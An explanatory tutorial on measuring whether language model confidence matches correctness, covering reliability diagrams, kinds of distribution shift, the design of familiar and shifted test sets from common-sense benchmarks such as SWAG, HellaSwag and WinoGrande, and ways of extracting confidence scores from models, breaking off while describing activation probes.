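# Measuring whether language model confidence tracks correctness, on familiar inputs, under distribution shift and on common-sense reasoning benchmarks

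## Confidence, correctness and distribution shift

A language model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model's answers are correct. Among answers given with 80% confidence, for example, about 80% should be right. Meteorologists applied the same test to rain forecasts long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. A language model whose confidence is accurate on one set of questions may be badly calibrated on another.

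### Calibration and the reliability diagram

Each test question yields two quantities. Correctness is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is a number from 0 to 1, taken as the model's probability that its answer is correct. A model is perfectly calibrated when, for every value p,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

where the vertical bar reads "given". Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate the equation with 100 predictions, each at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right. It does not tell us which 80. Calibration describes a population of answers, and a calibrated model can still be wrong often, provided that it is wrong at the rate its confidence implies.

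No finite test can check the equation exactly, since confidence can take any value and a test set may hold only one answer at 0.8137, so researchers usually group the answers. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, or bins (ten bins of width 0.1, say), and sort the answers into them by confidence. They then compute the mean confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against mean confidence. Points on the diagonal are calibrated. A point below it, such as mean confidence 0.9 with 60% correct, shows overconfidence, and a point above it shows underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and the share of correct answers across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each.

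Points on a reliability diagram are less trustworthy when they are based on few forecasts. *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a user guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, gives an example using rainfall forecasts made six days ahead. When the system gave a 90% chance of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, that much fell only 60% of the time. When it gave a 90% chance of more than 20 mm, that much fell 80% of the time. The second result is closer to the stated 90%, but the system had issued so few such forecasts that the guide advises very low confidence in that point. A reliability diagram alone does not show these counts, so it needs a histogram beside it.

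The same guide describes a common pattern in which the plotted line is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it somewhere in the middle, so high probabilities are too high and low ones are too low. These errors can cancel when averaged over the whole test set, leaving mean confidence equal to accuracy even though the probabilities at both ends of the scale are inaccurate.

### Accuracy and discrimination are separate matters

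Suppose it rains on three days in ten, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated and of no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. What is missing is discrimination, which for a language model means how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. (The usual measure of it is a number called AUROC.)

The table shows three imaginary models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Model A comes from *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), which uses it as an example to distinguish calibration from accuracy.

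| Model | Confidence given | Correct at that confidence | Calibrated? | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 on all 100 | 70 of 100 | Yes | None |
| B | 0.9 on 70, 0.8 on 30 | 70 of 70, 0 of 30 | No | Perfect |
| C | 0.9 on 50, 0.5 on 50 | 45 of 50, 25 of 50 | Yes | Partial |

These models have the same accuracy. A and C would tie on calibration alone, and B would rank first on discrimination alone, even though its answers at 0.8 confidence are always wrong.

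The two faults also differ in how easy they are to repair. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, call calibration "reliability" and use "resolution" for a forecast's ability to separate cases that turn out differently. They point out that statistical correction can, in principle, always supply reliability but never resolution. Replacing model B's 0.9s with 1 and its 0.8s with 0 would make it perfect. No such relabelling helps model A, because it gave every question the same number.

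A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared an old 5-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one on the same set of images. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

### What distribution shift changes

The probability in the calibration formula is taken over questions from a particular source, so calibration is a property of a model together with that source. A model that is well calibrated on one source may be poorly calibrated on another. Guo and colleagues, who also tested ways of correcting confidence, assumed that the training, correction and test data all came from one distribution. Much of the difficulty with language models arises when that assumption fails.

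In-distribution questions come from the same source as the data used to fit the model, or to fit a correction to its confidence. Out-of-distribution questions differ from that data in source, subject, difficulty or form. Both labels depend on which fitting data is meant. For example, if a model is fine-tuned (trained further) on science exams and its confidence is then corrected using questions about household objects, new questions about household objects are out-of-distribution for the fine-tuning but in-distribution for the correction.

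*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference between training and testing in the joint distribution of inputs and right answers, and distinguishes three main ways it can arise.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to any given input stays the same. This can still make calibration worse. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.8 to two types of question, and is right on 90% of the first type and 70% of the second. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it is right 80% of the time, so its point on the reliability diagram falls on the diagonal. On a new set containing only the second type, it is right 70% of the time and overconfident by ten percentage points. The model was already miscalibrated on each type, but the errors cancelled out in the original test set. A model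 that gave the right probability for each question would stay calibrated under covariate shift.

The second type, *prior probability shift*, is a change in the mix of answers, while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. For example, the word "always" might appear in 60% of yes-or-no questions whose answer is no and 20% of those whose answer is yes. If half of all answers are no, the answer to a question containing "always" is no 75% of the time, and a model that has learned this will answer "no" with confidence 0.75. On a set where only a fifth of the answers are no, the same response is right about 43% of the time, so even a model with perfect probabilities for the old set gives the wrong probabilities on the new one.

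*Concept shift* changes which answer is right for a given input. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language systems on unfamiliar data, gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. If only the right answers change and the inputs stay the same, the model's confidence also stays the same, so any change in the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from accuracy.

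Papers use the names of these shifts inconsistently. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that prior probability shift is also called "label shift" and "target shift", whereas the 2022 review uses "label shift" for what Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift. It is safer to describe a shift by what changed and what stayed fixed, though this can be hard to determine. According to the 2023 paper, data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from prior probability shift under its assumptions, so the choice depends on a belief about how the data arose. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where several things change together because they considered them rarer than the others and, at the time, impossible to solve. Such cases are hard to set aside in language, because a new subject often brings both new inputs and new meanings for old phrases.

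Researchers also disagree somewhat about how confidence should behave under shift. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, start from the idea that confidence should be low when a shift occurs. That suits a system meant to flag unfamiliar inputs, but calibration requires confidence to match accuracy. If a model still gets 90% of the unfamiliar questions right, its confidence should stay at 0.9, and lowering it would make the model underconfident.

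### From classifiers to models that write free text

Much of this theory was developed for classifiers, which are trained on one task to choose from a fixed list of labels. The training set was known, the classifier gave every label a probability, and the probability of the chosen label served as confidence. None of these conditions holds reliably for general-purpose language models.

Language models' training sets are now vast and often secret. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, draws on a broad mixture of text, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes two opposite effects of this breadth. It makes many subjects more familiar to the model, but it can also make the model look robust merely because a benchmark (a standard test set) resembles the pretraining data, even though the model would still fail if the goals or the form of interaction changed. Many studies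 presume that their test questions are new to the model. The 2022 review calls this "assumed shift" and cites BIG-bench, a large benchmark with tasks meant to measure generalisation in models whose training data were not public.

One solution is to work at a very small scale. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then adds one typo each to a chosen percentage of the words in the test text. This makes the shift indisputable and its size controllable, but only in a toy setting. For a full-sized model, the practical option is to define the shift relative to a dataset the experimenter does know, usually the one used for fine-tuning or for fitting the confidence correction. Similar questions may still have appeared in the pretraining data.

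Confidence is also harder to measure. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. Many different strings can express one answer ("the fridge", "in a refrigerator"), so the probability of any single string understates the model's probability for the answer. Training on human preferences and the method of picking each next word both distort the probabilities of individual words. The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, so nobody can add up the probabilities of all the correct ones. Researchers therefore use several substitutes, including a percentage that the model writes out and the agreement among repeated answers. These substitutes can give different results for the same model, so researchers have to specify which one they used when they report calibration.

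When an answer is a paragraph, someone must also judge whether it is correct. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this trouble because they have a fixed list of options and an answer key. This helps explain why so much calibration research still uses them.

### Which kind of miscalibration

Hu and colleagues argue that many failures of language models that researchers usually study separately are forms of miscalibration. They distinguish four:

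- *Probabilistic*: the outputs do not follow a distribution that the prompt specifies. Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time.
- *Semantic*: confidence in a claim does not match how often such claims are correct. A model confidently states that "strawberry" has two Rs.
- *Distributional*: the outputs cover too little of the range of valid responses, as when stories about a Black protagonist all use the same few slang words.
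- *Metacognitive*: the model misjudges its own competence and so chooses the wrong action, for example by spending a thousand tokens (word fragments) on 2 + 3.

The formula P(correct | confidence = p) = p describes semantic calibration, which is what "calibration" alone means from here on.

Hu and colleagues accept that the four overlap, and they offer the scheme as an aid to diagnosis without claiming a common cause. A single word may not suit all four. The scheme is useful for measurement because each of the four compares a different pair of things, so a good result on one need not carry over to another. For example, research they cite found models that correctly state a biased coin's 0.7 chance of heads when the prompt gives it, but then generate flips that don't follow that probability.

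The distinction between semantic and metacognitive faults matters most in practice. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that commits to a medical diagnosis on too little evidence. Its confidence may be far too high, which is a semantic fault that better calibration would fix. Or its confidence may be suitably low, but it answers anyway because its training favoured responding over asking for more information. Better calibration would not fix this metacognitive fault.

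### What depends on the answer

Calibrated confidence lets a person or program decide what to do with an answer before anyone knows whether it is right. They can, for example, use it, decline to answer, ask the user to clarify, look something up, or pass the question to a person. Guo and colleagues describe a diagnostic network that hands over to doctors when its confidence is low. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that in a chain of automated steps, confidence also determines whether the system acts, asks or stops, and an overconfident mistake carries into later steps.

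Distribution shift can make a confidence threshold lose money. Suppose a wrong answer costs $10 and a human check, which always catches the error, costs $2. Using an unchecked answer with probability p of being right costs $10 × (1 − p) on average, so skipping the check saves money when p is above 0.8. If the questions then change so that answers with confidence 0.85 are right only 70% of the time, the 0.8 threshold would still leave these answers unchecked, at an average cost of $3 each instead of the $2 for checking them.

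Some decisions only require confidence scores to rank answers well. For example, a team that reviews a fixed fifty answers a day should review the fifty with the lowest confidence. Calibration becomes necessary when someone sets a confidence threshold by weighing the consequences of each choice, or treats the confidence score as the probability that an answer is correct.

Published reports on new models give users little information about calibration. Hu and colleagues surveyed the technical reports of major models released after GPT-4 and found no calibration metrics in any of them. GPT-4's own report, published in 2023, had included calibration curves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no calibration metrics in a smaller check of recent releases from nine model families, which they describe as illustrative.

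## Choosing the familiar and the shifted test sets

Testing calibration under distribution shift requires at least two sets of questions, a familiar one that matches the data used for fitting and a shifted one that differs from it. Adding sets that differ progressively more can show whether calibration worsens gradually or all at once. Ideally, each set would differ from the previous one in only one way. Existing benchmarks rarely allow that, so much of the work is finding out what else differs.

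### Familiar relative to what

Pretraining data are mostly unknown, so experimenters can call a test set out-of-distribution only relative to a dataset they know. The label should include that dataset's name, as in "out-of-distribution relative to SWAG fine-tuning".

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the common-sense benchmark SWAG, then used other SWAG questions to fit a correction to the models' confidence. SWAG was the familiar source for both the models and the correction. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, left their models unchanged and fitted only a confidence score. In their experiments, a test set counts as shifted if it differs from the questions used to fit that score, regardless of what the models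 were trained on.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can make a shift look harmful when it is not. Suppose a model has memorised 40% of the familiar test set and answers those questions with 99% accuracy and confidence 0.99. On the other 60%, it is right 65% of the time, with confidence 0.8. Over the whole set, its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by 9 percentage points. On an unseen shifted set, the model might behave just as it does on the unmemorised questions and be overconfident by 15 points. The extra 6 points would look like an effect of the shift, but they appear only because the memorised answers lower the overconfidence measured on the familiar set. If the memorised questions are in the shifted set instead, they can hide harm that the shift does cause.

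A benchmark's answers can appear in a model's training data even if nobody has copied the benchmark itself. Many of the right endings in HellaSwag, SWAG's successor, are passages from the how-to site WikiHow, while a language model wrote the wrong ones. A model whose pretraining data included WikiHow may have been trained on the right endings but none of the wrong ones.

Experimenters can reduce the risk that a model has already seen the test questions by writing new ones after its training data ends, generating them at random, or keeping them private. If the developer has published the training data, experimenters can also search it for the questions. A search for exact matches will miss paraphrases and translations, so finding no matches lowers the risk but does not remove it.

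### Eight common-sense benchmarks

The sample items in this table are invented, with the right answer in bold.

| Benchmark | Task | Options | Questions | Item in its style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | Choose what happens next in a video | 4 | About 113,000 | A woman fills a kettle at the sink. She: **sets it on the stove** / pours the sink into a cup / swims to the far side / folds the water neatly |
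| HellaSwag | Continue a video caption or how-to passage | 4 | About 70,000 | How to repot a plant. Tip the pot on its side. **Slide the roots out gently.** / Bake the leaves until dry. / Glue the soil to the rim. / Paint the roots twice. |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer a question about everyday concepts | 5 | 12,247 | Where would you leave a dripping umbrella when visiting a friend? **hallway** / wardrobe / bed / beach / suitcase |
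| Social IQa | Infer motives, feelings or next actions | 3 | 37,588 | Priya stayed late to help Sam finish a report. How would Sam feel? **grateful** / jealous / bored |
| PIQA | Choose the workable way to do a physical task | 2 | About 2,000 for validation | To stop a wooden drawer sticking: **rub candle wax on its runners** / rub honey on its runners |
| WinoGrande | Fill a blank with the right person or thing | 2 | 40,398 for training, 1,267 for evaluation | Lena borrowed a coat from Ruth because _ had left hers at home. **Lena** / Ruth |
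| OpenBookQA | Apply elementary science to a situation | 4 | 5,957 | Which cup lets most heat from a drink reach your hand? **thin steel** / foam / thick wood / cork |
| StrategyQA | Answer yes or no by combining unstated facts | 2 | 2,780 | Could an adult giraffe stand upright in a standard shipping container? yes / **no** |

A benchmark's published size can vary with the release. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) reports 12,247 questions for the benchmark of that name, while *Beyond Language* (2020) gives 12,102. Some answer keys are also doubtful. In ratings from *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), the official answer is not always the option that people find most plausible.

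The wrong options matter as much as the question, because a model may find the right answer just by noticing which options look artificial. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) tried to prevent this in *SWAG* with adversarial filtering. They collected pairs of consecutive video captions, took the right ending from the second caption, and had a language model write 1,023 alternative endings for each pair. They then split the questions at random and trained simple classifiers on one part to tell real endings from generated ones. In the other part, they replaced generated endings that the classifiers easily rejected with ones that were harder to detect. They repeated this until the classifiers did little better than chance, and people checked the endings that remained.

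The filtering worked against weak classifiers but not against BERT, which reached 86.7% accuracy on SWAG after fine-tuning. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues found in *HellaSwag* (2019) that BERT picked the right ending 74.8% of the time even without the context. To build HellaSwag, they repeated the filtering with a better text generator and with BERT itself as the classifier, and added the WikiHow passages.

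Other benchmarks rely on people to write convincing wrong options. Talmor and colleagues built CommonsenseQA from ConceptNet, a database of relations between everyday concepts. A worker saw one concept, such as "river", and three others related to it in the same way, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The worker wrote three questions, each with a different one of the three as the right answer and the other two as wrong options, then added two more wrong options to each. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) took some wrong options from right answers to a different question about the same situation. For example, "I have slippery hands" may explain why someone spilled food, but it is a wrong answer to what the person will do next.

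The number of options limits how low confidence can go. When a model picks the most probable of k options and uses that probability as its confidence, its confidence is at least 1/k. The minimum is 0.5 on WinoGrande, which has two options, and 0.2 on CommonsenseQA, which has five. A model that guesses blindly with full confidence is therefore overconfident by 50 percentage points on WinoGrande and by 80 on CommonsenseQA. Switching between test sets with different numbers of options can change a model's calibration error even if the model knows equally little about both.

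### An adversarial successor

SWAG and HellaSwag share a task, a four-option format and one source of video captions. Desai and Durrett used SWAG as the familiar test set and HellaSwag as the shifted one, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 82% on SWAG to 42% on HellaSwag. Much of that fall reflects HellaSwag's greater difficulty, since Zellers and colleagues had selected its wrong endings to be hard for a similar model.

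The transfer experiments in the HellaSwag paper show roughly how much of the drop in accuracy between SWAG and HellaSwag comes from training on a different benchmark. BERT-Large, trained on SWAG, scored about 87% on SWAG and 35% on HellaSwag, a fall of 52 points. When it was trained on HellaSwag instead, it still scored only about 47% on HellaSwag. So about 12 of the 52 points come from having trained on the other benchmark, and about 40 remain even when the training and test questions come from the same source. These figures are approximate because the transfer test left out some of the validation questions.

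HellaSwag also changes the subject matter, dropping SWAG's film descriptions and adding WikiHow articles. The SWAG-trained model scored 28% on WikiHow, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The size of the shift also depends on the model. HellaSwag's difficulty was tuned to models of 2019, so both sets may be easy for a much stronger model.

HellaSwag also contains a cleaner shift. Its training set leaves out some activities and how-to categories, and its test set has 5,000 questions from familiar categories and 5,000 from unseen ones. Both halves have the same format and were built the same way, and people scored about 96% on each. The larger BERT scored 49.7% on familiar categories and 45.0% on unseen ones. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of unfamiliar topics, but the shift is small and applies only to models fine-tuned on HellaSwag.

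An unfamiliar test set can be easier than a familiar one. Talmor and colleagues split CommonsenseQA in two ways, once at random and once so that no question concept appeared in both training and test. BERT scored 55.9% on the random split and 63.6% on the one with unseen concepts. They suggest that memorising a concept's training answer misleads the model when the concept reappears in the test set with a different answer.

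### Nearby and distant subjects

Shifted test sets can also move step by step away from one subject. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on OpenBookQA. They tested a smaller shift with ARC, a set of school science questions with an Easy and a Challenge part, and a larger shift with the computer science, engineering, law and health questions from MMLU, which has exam-style questions on 57 subjects. All the questions have four answer options.

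| Test set | Accuracy after standard fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 79% |
| ARC-Easy | 78% |
| ARC-Challenge | 68% |
| MMLU health | 48% |
| MMLU computer science | 42% |
| MMLU engineering | 41% |
| MMLU law | 37% |

ARC-Easy gives the best-controlled comparison, because the source changes while accuracy barely changes. Comparing ARC-Easy with ARC-Challenge shows the effect of harder questions in a similar subject. Moving to MMLU changes subject, educational level and accuracy, any of which could explain worse calibration there.

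MMLU's chemistry and physics questions would make useful intermediate steps, because both subjects are closer than law to OpenBookQA's elementary science. MMLU has high-school and college versions of each, so the level can be changed while the subject stays roughly constant. Comparing college physics with law then changes the subject at a more similar level.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, think that moving from OpenBookQA to ARC or MMLU is a poor test of shift. Fine-tuning on most of these sets improves accuracy little, and performance depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. A law question may be very different from those in OpenBookQA but similar to thousands of pages in the pretraining data. The ladder of test sets orders questions by distance from the fine-tuning set, which may not match how unfamiliar they are to the model.

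### The same question in another form

Rewording gives tighter control, since every shifted question has a familiar counterpart with the same answer. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 23 models on four common-sense benchmarks and a reworked version of each. The models ranked in largely the same order on three of the reworked versions as on the originals, but not on WinoWhat, which paraphrases WinoGrande.

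A paraphrased question has the same number of options as the original and should require the same knowledge, but the rewording can change its difficulty by adding or removing an ambiguity. Contamination also confounds the comparison, because a model that has memorised the original wording loses that advantage on the paraphrase. A fall in accuracy could therefore reflect sensitivity to wording, lost memorisation or faulty paraphrasing. Asking people to answer both versions can help to rule out faulty paraphrasing.

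Some reworked benchmarks only filter the original questions. GoldenSwag, for example, keeps about 1,500 of HellaSwag's roughly 10,000 validation questions and leaves their text unchanged. This changes the mix of questions but does not test the effect of new wording.

A logic problem can keep its meaning while its representation changes completely. Samplawski and colleagues generated random Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs using operations such as AND and OR, and showed each one either as a text-character diagram or as a logical formula. The answer and number of options stay the same in both forms, and random generation makes it unlikely that the exact problems appeared in pretraining. Models trained on diagrams coped well with formulas, but not the other way around. One possible explanation is that diagrams are harder to read, in which case the shift changes difficulty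 as well as form. Testing the shift in both directions reveals such asymmetries. The circuits don't involve everyday knowledge, so common-sense tests are still needed alongside them.

Translating questions is another way to vary their form. Zollo and colleagues used PolyMath, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Arabic and Indonesian. They divided the languages into two groups in four different ways, such as Romance and non-Romance, and used each group once for fitting and once for testing, which gave eight experiments. Translation preserves the mathematics, but a model may be less skilled in some languages, and translators make mistakes. Translation can also change the right answer to a common-sense question, which adds concept shift to the change of language. For example, the answer to a question about what people normally eat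 for breakfast may differ between Jakarta and Rome.

### From mathematics to everyday questions

Training a model on mathematics and then testing its confidence on a benchmark such as CommonsenseQA is a much larger shift. This test is relevant to reasoning models, which learn to write out a long chain of steps before answering, often by training on problems whose answers a program can check. Programs can rarely check answers to everyday questions, so it matters whether confidence learned on mathematics carries over to them.

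The jump from competition mathematics to everyday questions, though, changes the subject, the form of the answer, the number of options and probably the amount of reasoning all at once, so any difference in the results is hard to attribute to one of them. Accuracy may rise rather than fall, because everyday questions can be easier than competition mathematics. The everyday benchmark may also have been in the pretraining data, which would make it new only relative to the mathematics stage.

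Intermediate test sets can narrow down the cause of worse calibration. An experimenter could test the model on new mathematics problems with free-form answers, then on the same problems with five options, then on five-option everyday questions. If calibration worsens when the options are added, the answer format is responsible. If it worsens only on the everyday questions, the change of subject is a more likely cause, though difficulty could still explain it.

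### Splitting the data

The familiar data must include three separate parts: one to train the model, one to adjust its confidence, and one to measure the result. Adjusting confidence using the training questions would be misleading, since models tend to be more accurate and more confident on those than on new questions. An experiment that uses an existing model without further training does not need the training part.

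1. **Record the versions.** Note the exact model and benchmark release, and name the dataset used at each stage of fitting.

2. **Group related questions.** Put questions with the same context, source article or underlying event in one group, along with any paraphrases and translations. Sap and colleagues did this for Social IQa by keeping all contexts based on one event in the same part.

3. **Assign whole groups at random.** The proportions depend on how much data there is. Yang and colleagues used 80% of each training set for fine-tuning and 20% for validation. Zollo and colleagues had 1,000 questions per dataset and set aside 40% for fitting. When they needed to learn a score as well as correct it, they halved that 40%. They averaged results over ten random splits, which reduces dependence on one lucky division.

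4. **Check that the correction and test parts match.** Social IQa's creators removed easier questions from the development and test sets but left them in the training set. A correction fitted to spare training questions would therefore face a small shift even on the "familiar" test. Splitting the development set avoids this problem. Desai and Durrett split theirs in half, giving 10,004 SWAG questions for the correction and another 10,004 for the test.

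5. **Make all choices on familiar data.** Settle the prompt, the confidence measure and the correction before looking at any shifted results. Choosing which saved version of the model to use also counts as fitting. Yang and colleagues used the same 20% to choose a version and to fit a correction, which saves data, but a separate part is safer when there is enough.

6. **Apply the unchanged system to every test set.** Desai and Durrett did not use HellaSwag's training questions at all. They did calculate which correction would have suited HellaSwag best, but that figure is a diagnosis, since it required labelled answers from the shifted set.

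Many benchmarks keep their official test answers private, so researchers often test on the public validation set, as Yang and colleagues did. They then need separate data for correcting the model's confidence.

### A worked choice

Suppose a team has fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on WinoGrande and wants to know whether the model's confidence remains reliable on other everyday questions. The team uses only benchmarks with two options per question, so that guessing still scores 50% on average, which rules out HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA.

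WinoGrande's training sets are nested, so the 40,398 questions in the largest set include all 2,558 in the medium set. The team fine-tunes on the medium set. To fit the correction, it follows Samplawski and colleagues in using questions from the 30,164 that appear only in the largest set. A random 2,000 of these should be enough for a simple correction.

| Test set | What changes from WinoGrande |
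|---|---|
| 1,267 WinoGrande evaluation questions | Nothing, if the check below succeeds |
| WinoWhat versions of the same questions | Wording |
| PIQA validation questions | Task and subject |
| StrategyQA questions | Task, subject, answer labels and number of facts to combine |

Before running the shifted tests, the team compares the model's accuracy on the 2,000 correction questions with its accuracy on the 1,267 evaluation questions. If the correction questions are clearly easier, the team takes the correction part from the evaluation questions instead and removes the WinoWhat versions of those questions from the test.

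All four public sets may be in the model's pretraining data, so the team writes 300 new questions in the style of WinoGrande and keeps them private. Volunteers answer the new questions and 300 of the public ones. If people do equally well on both but the model does much worse on the new questions, memorisation is a likely explanation. The team should then use the new questions as its familiar baseline, even though 300 answers will give a less precise estimate.

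## Getting a confidence number out of a language model

A language model's answer does not come with a confidence number, so the experimenter has to choose how to get one. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods, of which 11 need only the model's generated text and 16 need internal quantities such as token probabilities. Most of the 27 are variations on a few ideas, illustrated below with one question and invented numbers.

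*A smoke alarm chirps once a minute. What should its owner do?* (A) replace the battery, (B) leave the building, (C) open a window, or (D) call the fire brigade.

The model answers A, which is right.

### Option likelihoods

Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt lists the four options and asks for a letter, the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token can serve as confidence. Suppose they are 0.54, 0.30, 0.04 and 0.02, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Dividing each by their sum makes them add up to 1:

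confidence in option i = p_i / (p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D)

For A this gives 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60. The sum is also worth recording, because the renormalised figure doesn't show how much probability the four letters shared. If they shared only 5%, the model would probably have written something other than a letter.

This method takes a single pass through the model, but it requires token probabilities, which some commercial services restrict or withhold. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues could not get usable probabilities for DeepSeek's models or GPT-o3 (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026).

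The experimenter can also score the full text of each option. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This takes one pass per option and needs a service that scores text the model did not write. Every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1, so long options tend to get low scores. Length normalisation offsets this by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which for a text of L tokens is the total probability raised to the power 1/L. The table treats each word as one token.

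| Option | Tokens | Total probability | Share of total | Length-normalised | Share of length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, replace the battery | 3 | 0.040 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| B, leave the building at once | 5 | 0.010 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| C, open a window | 3 | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| D, call the fire brigade | 4 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Length normalisation has changed the highest-scoring answer from A to B. An experimenter who lets this score choose the answer would record a wrong answer with confidence 0.36, while one who keeps the model's written answer, A, would record a right answer with confidence 0.31. Either method is legitimate, provided the confidence and the correctness label refer to the same answer, a rule Kim and Kang (2026) state in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*.

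### The probability of "true"

Another approach is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 and called it P(True). Suppose the next token is "true" with probability 0.72 and "false" with probability 0.08. Renormalising over the two words gives a confidence of 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses the probability of the "true" option without renormalising it, so the confidence here would be 0.72. The method needs token probabilities and one extra pass. It also works for free-text answers, which have no options to compare.

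### Confidence that the model writes out

Verbalized confidence requires only the model's text output. The experimenter prompts the model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, then divides the confidence by 100. If the model writes "A, 95", its confidence is 0.95.

The prompt can instead ask for several guesses with a probability for each, a format that *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) calls verbalized top-k. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option and divided each number by the sum if they did not add up to 1. If the model gives the four smoke-alarm options 80, 30, 5 and 10, the sum is 125 and its confidence in A is 80 / 125 = 0.64. Models can also express confidence in hedging words, as in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), but the experimenter must then map each phrase to a number.

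Where token probabilities are available, the experimenter can use the model's whole distribution over confidence numbers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), each digit d from 0 to 9 stands for a tenth of the scale, represented by its midpoint:

confidence = sum over d of P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "7" a probability of 0.4, the weighted average confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87. Using only the most likely digit would give 0.95.

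### Confidence without an answer

A model can also estimate its chance of success without answering. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) showed models ten questions at a time, asked how many they could answer correctly, and collected the answers separately. On expert-level chemistry questions, GPT-4o's expected calibration error was 16.1% with this method and 48.5% when it stated its confidence with each answer.

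That comparison favors the new method, because a single number for ten questions lets errors on individual questions cancel out. Xu and colleagues also tested a prompt that asked for ten answers and a count of the correct ones, which gave an ECE of 30.6%. Separating confidence from answering therefore seems to help on hard questions beyond the effect of this cancellation, but it can worsen calibration on easy ones. Llama 3 70B got about 90% of college biology questions right, and its ECE was 17.1% with the answer-free method, compared with 1.4% with ordinary stated confidence.

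To show which answers need checking, a model has to rate its confidence on each question separately, because an estimate of how many answers out of ten are correct doesn't distinguish between them. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) collects per-question estimates both before and after the model solves each problem.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Sampling agreement uses the randomness in text generation. The experimenter asks the same question K times, groups the answers, and computes

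confidence = answers in the largest group / K

Suppose the model sees the smoke-alarm question without its options. Ten replies might be "replace the battery" four times, "change the battery" twice, "put in a fresh battery" once, "leave the house" twice and "I'm not sure" once. Confidence in the most common answer is 0.4 if we match exact strings and 0.7 if we group replies by meaning. Leaving out "I'm not sure" would raise the 0.7 to 7/9, or 0.78, but it would discard a sign of uncertainty. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues cluster wrong answers by meaning and count abstentions separately.

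Measuring agreement needs only the model's text, but it requires K answers per question, and ten samples can express confidence only in steps of 0.1. Zollo and colleagues reduce the sampling by using agreement between two samples to fit a correction. A more basic weakness is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Li and colleagues found such cases when they sampled ten answers per question from Llama-3-8B on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. These answers get a confidence of 1, and taking more samples does not help.

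### Classifiers trained on activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, or activations. A small classifier, usually called a probe, can learn to predict from these numbers whether the answer is right. A linear probe computes

confidence = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, and the weights w and the constant b come from fitting the probe to answers already marked right or wrong. If w · h + b is 1.1 for the smoke-alarm answer, the confidence is 0.75.

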